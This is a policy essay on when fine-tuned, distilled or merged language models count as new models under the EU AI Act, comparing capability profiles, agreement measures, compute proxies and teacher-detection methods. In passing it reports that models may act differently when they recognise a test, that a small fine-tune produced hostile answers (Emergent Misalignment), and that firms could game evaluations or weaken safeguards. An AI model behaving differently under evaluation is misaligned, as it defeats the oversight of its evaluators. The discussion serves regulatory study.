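Pacchiardi and colleagues worked out how to measure changes in a model's behaviour in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The centre released it on 14 October 2025 with five other studies by outside experts. The study reflects its authors' opinions, not the Commission's position, and sets no threshold. The authors see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and they leave the choice to policymakers, who would need to know how many modified models would count as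 new under each possible threshold.

### Capability profiles

A *capability profile* is a short list of scores, one for each broad ability. In a companion report, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues start with 14 abilities taken from research on human and machine intelligence and keep the four they consider most relevant to general-purpose models. They recommend using a language model to grade how much of each ability a test question requires, following a written rubric. Evaluators then measure how the tested model's success rate falls as the required level rises. The score for each ability is roughly the level at which the model gets half the questions right.

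There are two simple ways to compare the profiles of an original model and a modified one. The *L1* distance adds up the sizes of the differences between their scores, whether they are gains or losses. The *L∞* distance is the size of the largest difference. The scores in this example are invented.

| Ability | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
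| Comprehension and expression | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| **L1 distance from the original** | | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| **L∞ distance from the original** | | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Model A might come from a firm that fine-tuned the original on mathematics, and Model B from a firm that compressed it crudely to save memory. Only Model B counts as new under an L1 threshold of 1.5, whereas only Model A does under an L∞ threshold of 1.

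Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it takes every ability into account and because successive changes add up. Suppose one firm raises a model's reasoning score by 0.6 and the next raises its comprehension score by 0.6. The L1 distance from the first model is then 1.2, while the L∞ distance is still 0.6. A regulator could therefore measure the total change made by a chain of modifiers by comparing the latest model with the first, without collecting each firm's records. The steps add up only if they don't undo each other. If the second firm had instead lowered the reasoning score by 0.6, the distance would return to zero, which seems right, although the total compute would still include what both firms used.

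As the table shows, small losses across all abilities can count for more under L1 than a large gain in one, even though the large gain is usually the greater worry for safety. Random error in the four scores also adds up.

### Answer-by-answer agreement

Evaluators could also check whether the two models give the same answer to each question. Plain agreement is misleading, because two accurate models will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

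CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For questions with n options, and models that answer correctly with frequencies a and b,

chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) ÷ (n − 1)

The first term is the chance that two independent models are both right, and the second is the chance that they make the same mistake. A CAPA of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected between independent models of the same accuracy, and a negative value means less than that.

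Suppose the original and the modified model each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or 0.653. If they give the same answer to 90 questions, CAPA is (0.9 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.71. If they give the same answer to 70, CAPA is 0.13.

This version uses only the answers the models choose. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, which captures more information, but an exact copy of a model can score well below 1 against the original. For example, if a model always gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of the other three, its CAPA with itself is 0. A regulator using the full version would first have to compare the original with itself and then measure how far the modified model's score falls below that result.

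CAPA also needs questions that the models still get wrong. If the original model gets 95% right and the modified model gets 100% right, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so CAPA is 0 even though the models differ on only one question in twenty. This rules out many older benchmarks, on which the best models get nearly every question right.

Some differences in a model's output come from how it is run. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 prompts and compared its most likely next token under different numerical settings with a high-precision reference. Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic changed the token on 0.6% of prompts, and storing the weights in 8 bits changed it on 4.4%. Any threshold has to allow for differences like these, or moving a model to another server could make it count as new.

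### When the two measures disagree

CAPA and capability profiles can show very different amounts of change for the same modification. Suppose the original and modified models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but have no wrong answers on the same questions. They agree on only 60 questions, and CAPA is −0.15. Yet their capability profiles are identical if the two sets of missed questions are equally difficult.

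Suppose the original and modified models take a test of 1,000 questions. They give identical answers to the 900 easier ones and get 700 of those right. On the 100 hardest, the original gets 30 right, and the modified model gets those 30 and another 60. If they also give the same wrong answers to four of the remaining ten, CAPA is 0.84, which suggests that little has changed. But the modified model answers 90% of the hardest questions correctly instead of 30%, so its capability score would rise considerably.

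Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the wide range of tasks it can do. Comparing models answer by answer would require an impractically large set of benchmarks to cover that range. Profiles also predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, and regulators could reuse the same tests to decide whether a model is general-purpose. They accept that a model that has only improved at a few specific tasks will not count as new when profiles are compared, and that a regulator worried about a particular field could use answer-by-answer tests there.

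This makes their preferred measure less sensitive than the Commission's standard, under which a significant change in capabilities is enough. For Composer 2, whose gains varied widely even between programming tests, a profile of four broad abilities might show only a modest change. The four abilities also leave out several that matter for safety, including planning and social interaction, which were both among the original 14. A firm could fine-tune a model to be much better at carrying out long plans or persuading people without changing the four scores much.

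### Looking for a cheaper substitute

Because testing takes time, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider *proxies*, figures from the training process that might predict how much behaviour will change. These include the money spent, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, the size of the change to the weights and the number of weights changed. Compute does not work as a proxy for some modifications, such as quantisation, which needs almost none. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that removing an ability from a model is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of training can have very different effects.

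They propose finding out by experiment, one type of modification at a time:

1. Choose a type of modification, such as quantisation, and the figures that describe it.
2. Vary those figures systematically on several models.
3. Measure how far each capability profile moves.
4. If the figures predict the movement well enough, convert the threshold for profiles into a threshold for the figures.

One proposed experiment is to quantise three older models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and compare the profiles. *ACE-Compression* (2026) is similar but compares benchmark scores instead of profiles. On an instruction-following test, a 4-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model satisfied every instruction in 72.1% of prompts, compared with 71.7% for the original. Most of the other models also scored close to their originals.

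No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) came closest in *RL's Razor*, where they looked for the best predictor of *forgetting*, the loss of old abilities during new training. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, then tested each on six unrelated benchmarks. To compare many predictors with less compute, they repeated the experiment with a small network that classifies images.

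In the image experiment, the size of the change to the weights predicted forgetting poorly. Three ways of measuring it explained between 34% and 58% of the variation. A measure of how far the model's *outputs* had drifted explained 96%, and in the language models it explained 71%. The drift measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over possible answers of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability the original model gives to an answer, and q is the probability the modified model gives to it. If the original is evenly split between two answers and the modified model is split 60 to 40, the divergence is 0.02. If the modified model is split 90 to 10, it is 0.51.

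Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift only on the new task, so a modifier could use this measure to predict forgetting without testing every old ability. But measuring drift still requires running both the original and modified models, and the study didn't test compute as a predictor. Forgetting is also only part of behavioural change, and a regulator has to consider new abilities too.

Later results make output drift look less dependable. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which estimates drift from 100 examples, reports a correlation of only 0.52 between drift and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and more drift did not always mean more forgetting. This is consistent with a theorem in *TMS* (2026), which limits the change in a model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the average of √(2 × KL). Here KL is the drift measured on the same prompts as the score, with the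 two models' roles in the formula swapped. A drift of 0.02 on every prompt therefore limits the change to 20 percentage points, while a drift of 0.5 gives a limit of 100 points, which rules nothing out. Small drift is thus good evidence that a score has barely changed, but large drift proves very little about how much it has changed. Long answers make this problem worse because small differences at each token add up.

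### How badly compute predicts change

The evidence on compute is indirect, but most of it counts against the one-third rule. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,523 hard mathematics problems. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only 13 extra numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1. With 196 extra numbers it reached 53.2, and another team that had trained all 7.6 billion parameters reached 55.2. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from training every parameter, so for this kind of training the number of changed parameters is nearly useless as a measure of how far behaviour has changed.

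The run also used very little compute. The model went through the set of problems three times, making eight attempts at each problem every time. Even if every prompt and attempt had the maximum length, generating the attempts and training on them would take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. That is roughly 0.01% of the compute in the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about one three-thousandth of the one-third rule's threshold.

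Researchers had already shown in 2025 that training on very little data can greatly change what a model can do. Morris and colleagues cite work in which a thousand worked examples were enough to teach a model to reason, and other work in which reinforcement learning succeeded, in some settings, with a single example. At 10,000 tokens each, a thousand examples come to 10 million tokens, or 0.00007% of 15 trillion. Such training probably works partly by bringing out abilities the original model already had, and some gains come from using examples written by a stronger model. The Qwen models' pre-training data may also have included similar problems. For a regulator, though, an ability that users can now use is a change whether or not it was latent before.

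Small fine-tunes can change a model's conduct as well as its skills, and can weaken its safeguards. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. When the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a security class, the effect almost disappeared. The two fine-tunes used almost the same compute and nearly the same text, but only the first produced a significantly different model.

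Training on more data can change a model less. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and measured how far their general abilities and habits deteriorated. Training on 60,000 model answers caused an average decline of 12.7%, while training on 126,000 pairs of better and worse answers caused a decline of 2.4%. A check under matched conditions gave 2.7%, so the difference in data does not explain the gap.

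The result also depended on the starting model. After the same training on model answers, Google's Gemma models became 39% less wordy and the Qwen models 3% less wordy. Repeated runs by Choi and colleagues showed that even the random seed can matter.

Proxies work better within a single method. Thede and colleagues found that letting low-rank adaptation train more weights increased forgetting but also improved results on legal tasks. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on chemistry made a model's outputs drift much further than low-rank adaptation did. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), training 1.5-billion-parameter models to reason caused more drift than ordinary instruction training. A regulator might therefore find a usable proxy for each common method, as Pacchiardi and colleagues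 hope, but a single figure seems unlikely to work for all methods.

None of these experiments used close to a third of the original model's compute. They show that the one-third rule misses many large changes, but they don't contradict the Commission's expectation that modifications above the threshold will usually be significant.

### Tendencies that capability scores miss

A model can keep all its abilities and use them differently. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) contains a sample record for a fine-tuned model that recommended urgent medical care in 10.8% of cases, down from 29.0%. The record lists this drop as evidence for deciding whether the update was a substantial modification under the AI Act, but states that the Act sets no numerical threshold. The model's capability profile might not change, because the model might still be able to recognise urgent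 symptoms.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested adding a profile of *propensities*, meaning what a model tends to do. Three of the four researchers have since helped to develop one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that more of an ability is normally better, whereas a model can have too much or too little of a tendency. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. An overly cautious model will take the $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500.

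Their formula therefore gives each question an ideal band, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. Leaving out a scaling factor, the chance that a model with tendency t succeeds is

S(t − l) × S(u − t)

where S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The result is high only when t is inside the band. In tests on six families of models, tendencies estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on others, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone.

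*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, need for power, altruism and manipulativeness. The instruments are still rough. When a language model independently judged the ideal band for each of nearly 8,400 questions, it matched the intended band exactly in 30.5% of cases and was within one level at both ends in 83.2%. Even with better instruments, adding all 28 tendencies to an L1 distance would be a mistake, because an increase in talkativeness would count as much as an equal increase in manipulativeness. A regulator would do better to set separate limits for the few tendencies that matter for risk.

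### Who runs the tests, and on what

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that testing may be "moderately burdensome", but the computing would cost little. Thede and colleagues' test suite has about 19,300 questions, so running it three times on both the original and the modified model would produce about 116,000 answers. For the 7-billion-parameter example, at 2,000 tokens per answer, this would take one chip about 18 hours even at a tenth of its training efficiency, and cost less than $40 at $2 an hour. The staff who set up the tests and interpret the results would cost far more. If original developers published their own models' results, modifiers would have to test only the modified model. The AI Office could also run the tests itself, which would spare small firms the burden and remove the temptation to report a flattering result.

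Whether a model appears to have changed can depend on which tests are used. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same study scored 0.4% higher on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning and 0.7% higher at following instructions, but 16.4% lower on tests of how well its abilities held up in other languages. A modifier who tested the model only in English could honestly report almost no change.

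A dishonest modifier could train the modified model to repeat the original's answers to any published questions, so that the two appear to behave alike. The AI Office would therefore need a secret set of questions, replaced regularly. It would also have to decide which tools the models may use, since a model with web search can do things that the same model can't do alone.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Comparing the original and modified models helps a little, because the effect cancels out if it is the same in both. But the comparison will miss a change that appears only when the model doesn't recognise a test. Evaluators can make tests resemble ordinary use, or compare the two models' answers to a sample of real requests, but they can't be sure that either method has worked. Measuring training compute avoids this problem, because a model's behaviour can't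 alter a training log.

A different objection to measuring total change is that every useful modification changes something. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that the modifier declare in advance what the update should affect, and that evaluators count only changes in the model's decisions outside that area, which the paper calls leakage. The medical company from the earlier example could declare medical questions as its area and show that the model behaves as before on everything else. But a firm could also declare a dangerous area and pass with no leakage, so a regulator would still have to judge whether the declared change was acceptable.

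A regulator could limit the burden by requiring tests only for modifications that use more than a small amount of compute, but this threshold is hard to set. If it were 0.1% of the original's training compute, a modifier of the 7-billion-parameter model could train on 15 billion tokens without testing, so the medical company and the 13-number experiment would both be exempt. If it were 0.001%, or 150 million tokens, both would need tests, but the shop with its returns policy, a firm that used a thousand examples to teach the model to reason, and Betley and colleagues' fine-tune would still be exempt.

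The screen therefore works better as one of several triggers, alongside the one Williams and colleagues suggest, which is knowingly weakening a model's safeguards. Small modifications of the most capable models could be given a short test first, and only models whose scores changed noticeably would need the full set. With 400 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall in urgent-care advice from 29% to 11%.

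## Models made by distillation or merging

A compute ratio and a comparison of behaviour both require a single original model, which distilled and merged models often lack. A distilled student need not contain any of its teacher's weights, since its own may start as random numbers or come from a third company's model. A merged model combines the weights of at least two originals, and merging them takes almost no computation.

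### What the European Union counts

The European Commission's annex on estimating training compute covers both distillation and merging. The table shows how the annex applies under the Commission's two definitions of training compute, a narrow count for ordinary models and a cumulative count for assessing systemic risk.

| Compute used for | Narrow count | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student on the teacher's outputs | Included | Included |
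| Training the teacher | Left out | Left out |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Probably left out | Included |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Left out | Left out |
| Training weights that a developer later merges or starts from | Unclear | Included |

The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. It gives no reason for leaving out the teacher's training, but a practical one is that an outside developer rarely knows how much compute that training used.

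Generating data can take more compute than training on it. If generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, this happens whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student, even if the developer keeps every sample and uses it once.

Suppose a company trains a 100-billion-parameter student from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, all generated by its own teacher model, which has 200 billion active parameters. Training takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the data takes 4.8 × 10^24, so the cumulative count is 1.2 × 10^25 and the Act presumes systemic risk. If the company publishes the data, the count falls to 7.2 × 10^24 and the presumption no longer applies, although the weights are identical. The Commission's reason for excluding published data doesn't fit this case, because the company knows which data it generated. Publication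 has some value because it lets outsiders inspect the data, but it doesn't make the student less capable.

The European Commission added the exceptions for teacher models and public data after its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). Under that draft, developers who bought synthetic data, or generated it with somebody else's model, could have given a reasonable estimate of how many samples were discarded, because they may not know the number.

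According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the final text requires the compute count for distilled and quantised versions of a model above 10^23 FLOP to include the compute that went into the original. This is a natural reading for quantised models, since they inherit the original's weights, but it contradicts the annex for distilled models unless they also start from the original's weights. That can happen when a developer deletes parts of a large model and trains what is left on the full model's outputs.

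Whoever trains a student from scratch is its developer, because no existing model has been modified. But the student may fall below the compute threshold for general-purpose models. Training a 3-billion-parameter student on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the 10^23 threshold, even if a large teacher used ten times as much compute to generate the data. The Commission could still classify the student as general-purpose based on its capabilities, but only if it knew about the model.

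### DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering, and six smaller models distilled from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), four of the six started from models in Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama models. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which DeepSeek then trained on R1's outputs.

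The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the pre-training data as 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model. DeepSeek then fine-tuned that model on about 800,000 samples of up to 32,768 tokens each, in two or three passes. If every sample were the maximum length and DeepSeek made three passes, the student would have trained on 79 billion tokens, using 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.44% of the base model's compute.

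The true figure is probably much lower. The samples appear to have averaged about 5,400 tokens, which would make the added compute about 0.07% of the base. At the chip speed in the Commission's example, that is roughly 1,400 hours on one H100, or $2,800 at $2 an hour.

Counting the compute used to generate the samples would hardly change this. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so even if DeepSeek threw away nine samples for each one it kept, generation would add only about 0.1%. Counting the teacher's own training would matter much more. A third of the base model's compute is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training R1 almost certainly took more than that. DeepSeek is therefore far below the one-third threshold only because the Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute.

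This small addition gave DeepSeek a large improvement. It reports that its distilled models reason better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) adds that the 32-billion-parameter distilled model outperformed o1-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on coding and mathematical reasoning. The paper also notes that small models did better when distilled than when trained directly with the same reinforcement learning, which suggests that they gained something from the teacher model that they could not easily have learned through reinforcement learning.

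Later work has mostly reduced the training needed for gains of this kind. A thousand worked examples have since been enough to teach a model to reason, compared with the 800,000 that DeepSeek used. Such training probably works partly by bringing out abilities the base model already has, so only some of the gain comes from the teacher model.

Under the Commission's general standard, DeepSeek's student looks like a new model, because its capabilities changed significantly. DLA Piper's lawyers say they have seen institutions materially change open models with small datasets and far less than a third of the original compute, and they think a significant change is possible well below that threshold. But under the one-third rule alone, DeepSeek is not the student's provider. No one is then responsible for the student, although Alibaba is responsible for the base model and DeepSeek for R1. If DeepSeek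 did count as the student's provider, it would have until August 2027 to comply, because the student came out before August 2025.

It's better to treat the base model, rather than the teacher, as the original and test whether the student's behaviour has changed significantly. If the teacher were the original, DeepSeek would have made a smaller version of its own model and would owe the duties for it. But a firm that distilled another company's very large model would have used a tiny fraction of the teacher's compute, so it would not be the provider, and the teacher's developer might have to answer for a model it had never seen.

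### The clause New York dropped

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature passed that year, defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model distilled from one of those, if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The bill described distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

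At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a 32-billion-parameter student on 23 trillion tokens. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's student would have cost at most about $17,000. The clause would therefore have covered students that a developer trained more or less from scratch, but missed nearly all those that started from an existing base model.

It had other gaps. The duties applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a newcomer could have spent $6 million distilling one without taking on any of them. The teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind, so models distilled from other students were left out. The definition also excluded students as large as their teachers and students trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader.

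The New York State Senate's 2026 amending bill repealed and replaced this text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the bill removed both the distillation clause and the dollar threshold. The replacement follows California's definition, which counts changes to "a preceding foundation model". A teacher that shares no weights with its student is hardly a preceding model in that sense, so its compute probably doesn't count, and the student can fall outside the Act however dangerous the teacher is.

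Losing the clause mattered less in New York than this suggests, because it would have covered so few student models. The idea behind it was still sound. A student can acquire a teacher model's dangerous abilities for a small fraction of what the teacher cost to train, and a law that counts only the student's compute will miss those abilities.

### Distillation without permission

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* that the leading AI companies have repeatedly complained that competitors distil their models on an industrial scale. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by looking for suspicious patterns in requests, such as related internet addresses.

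These disputes over contracts and competition don't settle who owes safety duties. A company that accuses a rival of copying wants compensation or an end to the copying, not to become the provider of the rival's model. It also couldn't do a provider's work, because it doesn't have the student's weights or the rest of its training data and can't withdraw the student from sale. The rival has the weights and data and can withdraw the model, so the duties should fall on the rival whether or not it had permission.

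A breach of contract makes the paperwork less reliable, because a company that trained on outputs it was forbidden to use has a reason to describe them vaguely in its public training summary. The teacher model's developer has request logs but can't tell from them what the customer did with the answers. A regulator would need both companies' records to work out what happened.

### Merging two large models

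Suppose a firm downloads two 70-billion-parameter models from different developers, each trained on 14.3 trillion tokens. Training each model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so neither reaches the systemic-risk threshold. The firm averages the models by adding each pair of matching weights and halving the result. This takes 2 operations per weight, or 1.4 × 10^11 in all, which a single chip can do in far less than a second. But the cumulative count includes the compute used to train both original models, so the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the Act presumes systemic risk.

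Whether the firm is the provider is much less clear, and the guidelines support at least four answers.

1. **The firm modified a model.** Its own 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP is nothing beside 6 × 10^24, so it is not the provider. The merged model is then above the systemic-risk line and nobody owes the safety duties.
2. **The firm added one model to the other.** The second model's compute counts as the modification, which comes to 100% of the first, so the firm is the provider. The annex offers some support, since it counts the compute behind merged weights, but it does so for the finished model's total and not for the modification.
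3. **The firm developed a new model.** It is the provider under the Act's basic definition, because it made a model and put it on the market under its own name. The one-third rule never comes into it.
4. **The firm significantly changed the systemic risk.** By taking the count past 10^25, it met the Commission's general standard, whatever its own compute.

The second answer depends on which model is treated as the original. If one model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the other took 10^24, the modification is 17% when the larger model is the original and 600% when the smaller one is. The third answer avoids this problem but is too broad, because by the same reasoning anyone who fine-tunes a model could be said to have developed a new one.

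The fourth is the most sensible, and the consultation draft came close to stating it. The draft had a rule for modifiers who took the total compute past 10^25 FLOP and could be expected to know how much the original had used. The European Commission explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risk, since the original's developer had no duty to. That reasoning applies equally to a merger of two such models, but the final guidelines omit the rule. The firm's lawyers would argue that the Commission considered the rule and dropped it, and the Commission would have to reply that its general standard already covers the case.

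The sum of 1.2 × 10^25 is probably too high as a measure of what the merged model can do. Further training usually teaches a model something, but averaging two models may produce one that is worse than either. Simple averaging rarely works unless both models were derived from the same base model, because otherwise weights in the same position serve unrelated functions.

A common base also affects how the compute is totaled. Suppose two firms each add 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the same base, which took 5.5 × 10^24, and a third firm merges the results. Adding the two models' totals again gives 1.2 × 10^25, but this counts the base twice. Counting each operation once gives 6.5 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The annex doesn't mention shared ancestors, but counting them once is surely right, since the developer of the base trained it only once. Merges of models with a common base, which are the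 most likely to work, are therefore among the least likely to cross the threshold.

The count also doesn't depend on the proportions in which models are mixed. A firm that mixes 1% of one model into 99% of another adds all of the first model's compute to the total.

Most people who merge mid-sized models could probably rebut the presumption, but they would still have to notify the Commission and argue their case. That is a heavy burden for a hobbyist whose merge took seconds on a laptop. The AI Office could reduce this burden by accepting a standard set of test results showing that the merged model is no more capable than the models it came from.

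### Blends and borrowed know-how

Customs officials usually don't treat a mixture of goods as a new product. Frozen mixed vegetables, for example, keep their separate origins, and customs rules typically class simple mixing as a "minimal operation", one too minor to change a product's origin. If regulators treated model merging the same way, the original developers would remain responsible for the merged model, however many of them there were.

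Listing every source works for mixed vegetables because naming four countries only makes the label longer. Listing four providers for a merged model would make four companies responsible for something none of them had tested. A cook could also sort the peas from the carrots, whereas each averaged weight differs from the weights that went into it. Although merging is more like stirring than baking, its result may be closer to cookies, which become a new product when a factory bakes them.

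Trade law's tolerance for small quantities is more useful. An allowance like NAFTA's 7% would keep a model's compute count from doubling when 1% of another model is merged into it. A regulator would have to exclude merges intended to weaken safeguards from the allowance, since merging in a small amount of another model might be enough to weaken them.

Distillation has no close counterpart among blends, because none of the teacher's weights end up in the student. The teacher's contribution is more like know-how, which origin rules largely ignore. NAFTA's net-cost formula, for example, subtracted royalties, a common way to pay for someone else's technology. Similarly, the Commission can count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs but never the compute used to train the teacher.

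A regulator could instead count a share of the teacher's training compute toward each student, in proportion to how many of the teacher's tokens the student used. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and generates 10^15 tokens over its lifetime. A student that used 4.3 billion of them, about as many as DeepSeek's samples contained, would be assigned 2 × 10^21 FLOP. For the distilled Qwen model, that would be 0.06% of the base model's training compute, far below the one-third threshold. Compute is a poor measure of what passes from teacher to student, because counting a proportional share would make almost no difference, while counting the teacher in full would make almost every distiller a provider.

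### Testing for shared weights

All these rules depend on knowing which models a model was derived from, and its developer may not disclose this. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to identify the source models by examining the model itself.

Shared weights are easier to test for. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights in the same positions are almost uncorrelated. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually have a correlation near 1 with the original's. An equal merge of two unrelated models would have a correlation of about 0.71 (1 ÷ √2) with each, if their weights vary by similar amounts. If the two models share a base, the tester can subtract the base's weights first and compare what is left.

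Comparing two models' weights requires access to both files, which a regulator can demand but an outsider often can't get. A developer can also disguise a copy by reordering the units inside the network, along with their connections. The outputs stay the same, but the weights won't match the original's until the tester works out the new order.

Testers can also compare models using their outputs alone. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test based on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. Testers send many varied prompts to the suspected copy, the suspected original and other models, then check whether the first two agree more often than unrelated models would. The test has no fixed threshold, such as agreement on 20% of prompts, because heavy fine-tuning lowers agreement and unrelated models sometimes agree by chance. Larger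 changes make the original harder to recognise, so the test should work least well on the large modifications that matter most under the one-third rule.

### Testing for a teacher

A student model inherits only patterns of behavior from its teacher, and other models may share those patterns. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates by comparing the models' writing. Shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech were more useful, because students tended to reproduce their teachers' usual patterns. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that uses the student's weights but needs neither the teacher's weights nor the training data. This method can also pick the teacher from a list of candidates.

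Rawat and colleagues report the most detailed results. They compare the student with an earlier version of itself by collecting answers from each candidate teacher and measuring each version's *loss* on them. Loss is lower when a model gives the answer's words a higher probability. The most likely teacher is the one whose answers show the largest fall in loss from the earlier version to the later one.

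The student's losses need to be compared with the earlier version's, because one model's answers may have been easier to predict before distillation. In an invented example, the loss on Llama's answers falls from 0.55 in the earlier version to 0.50 in the student, while the loss on R1's answers falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The larger fall suggests that R1 was the teacher, even though the student's loss is lower on Llama's answers.

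In controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues distilled three teachers into small models and kept the 19 students that had improved. Their method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Using loss without the student's earlier version, they could identify the teacher for two of the seven students taught by Llama and none of the other twelve. The method also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all six of DeepSeek's distilled models and of s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained on R1's outputs.

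The test performs much worse when nobody knows whether the true teacher is on the list. The tester then needs a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the runner-up.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Threshold set using other students of the same teachers | 83% of decisions correct |
| Threshold set without the teacher in question | 61% of decisions correct |
| Students of Llama that the test detected | 1 of 7 |
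| Wrong teacher named, with the true one off the list and absent when the threshold was set | 5 of 19 students |
| Seven real models taught by R1, threshold set on the other six | 26 of 28 decisions correct |

The fourth row is the most worrying for a regulator because it means accusing a company of copying a model it may never have used. The method also assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training, but commercial developers may use several teachers at different stages.

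Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, the test's accuracy fell to zero. Companies that sell access to reasoning models often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the test may fail in the disputes where somebody would want to use it. The researchers found a different clue for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use rare typographic characters unusually often. Students of o1 do this too, but so, to a lesser degree, do three of Google's Gemma models that the researchers had no reason to think were students of o1. The researchers treat the pattern as a hint rather than proof.

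They also tried the method on models whose teachers are unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was well ahead of the other candidate teachers when they used the November 2024 preview version for comparison. They call this result preliminary. If it's right, DeepSeek built student models on Alibaba's weights while Alibaba trained a model on DeepSeek's outputs, so a family tree with one original at the top wouldn't accurately describe either company's models.

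Even a correct match is weak evidence of how much the teacher contributed. In one experiment, the method identified the teacher after the student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers, too few for anyone to consider the teacher's developer the student's maker.

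## How origin rules were circumvented and how the law responded

Every test for who made a model depends on someone honestly reporting which model they started from and how they changed it. Customs officials likewise depend on importers, who often save money by misreporting where their goods were made. Since the 1980s, governments have added rules against companies that satisfy the wording of a trade measure while defeating its purpose. Several of those rules could be adapted to compute thresholds.

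### Fraud, light assembly and real moves

*Transshipment* means moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination. Most of it is ordinary logistics. It becomes illegal when someone uses the stop to claim a false origin.

Suppose a lamp costs $100 and the American tariff is 50% on Chinese lamps and 20% on Vietnamese ones. A Chinese exporter could save $30 a lamp through fraud, by shipping finished lamps to a Vietnamese port, changing the labels and invoices, and declaring the lamps Vietnamese.

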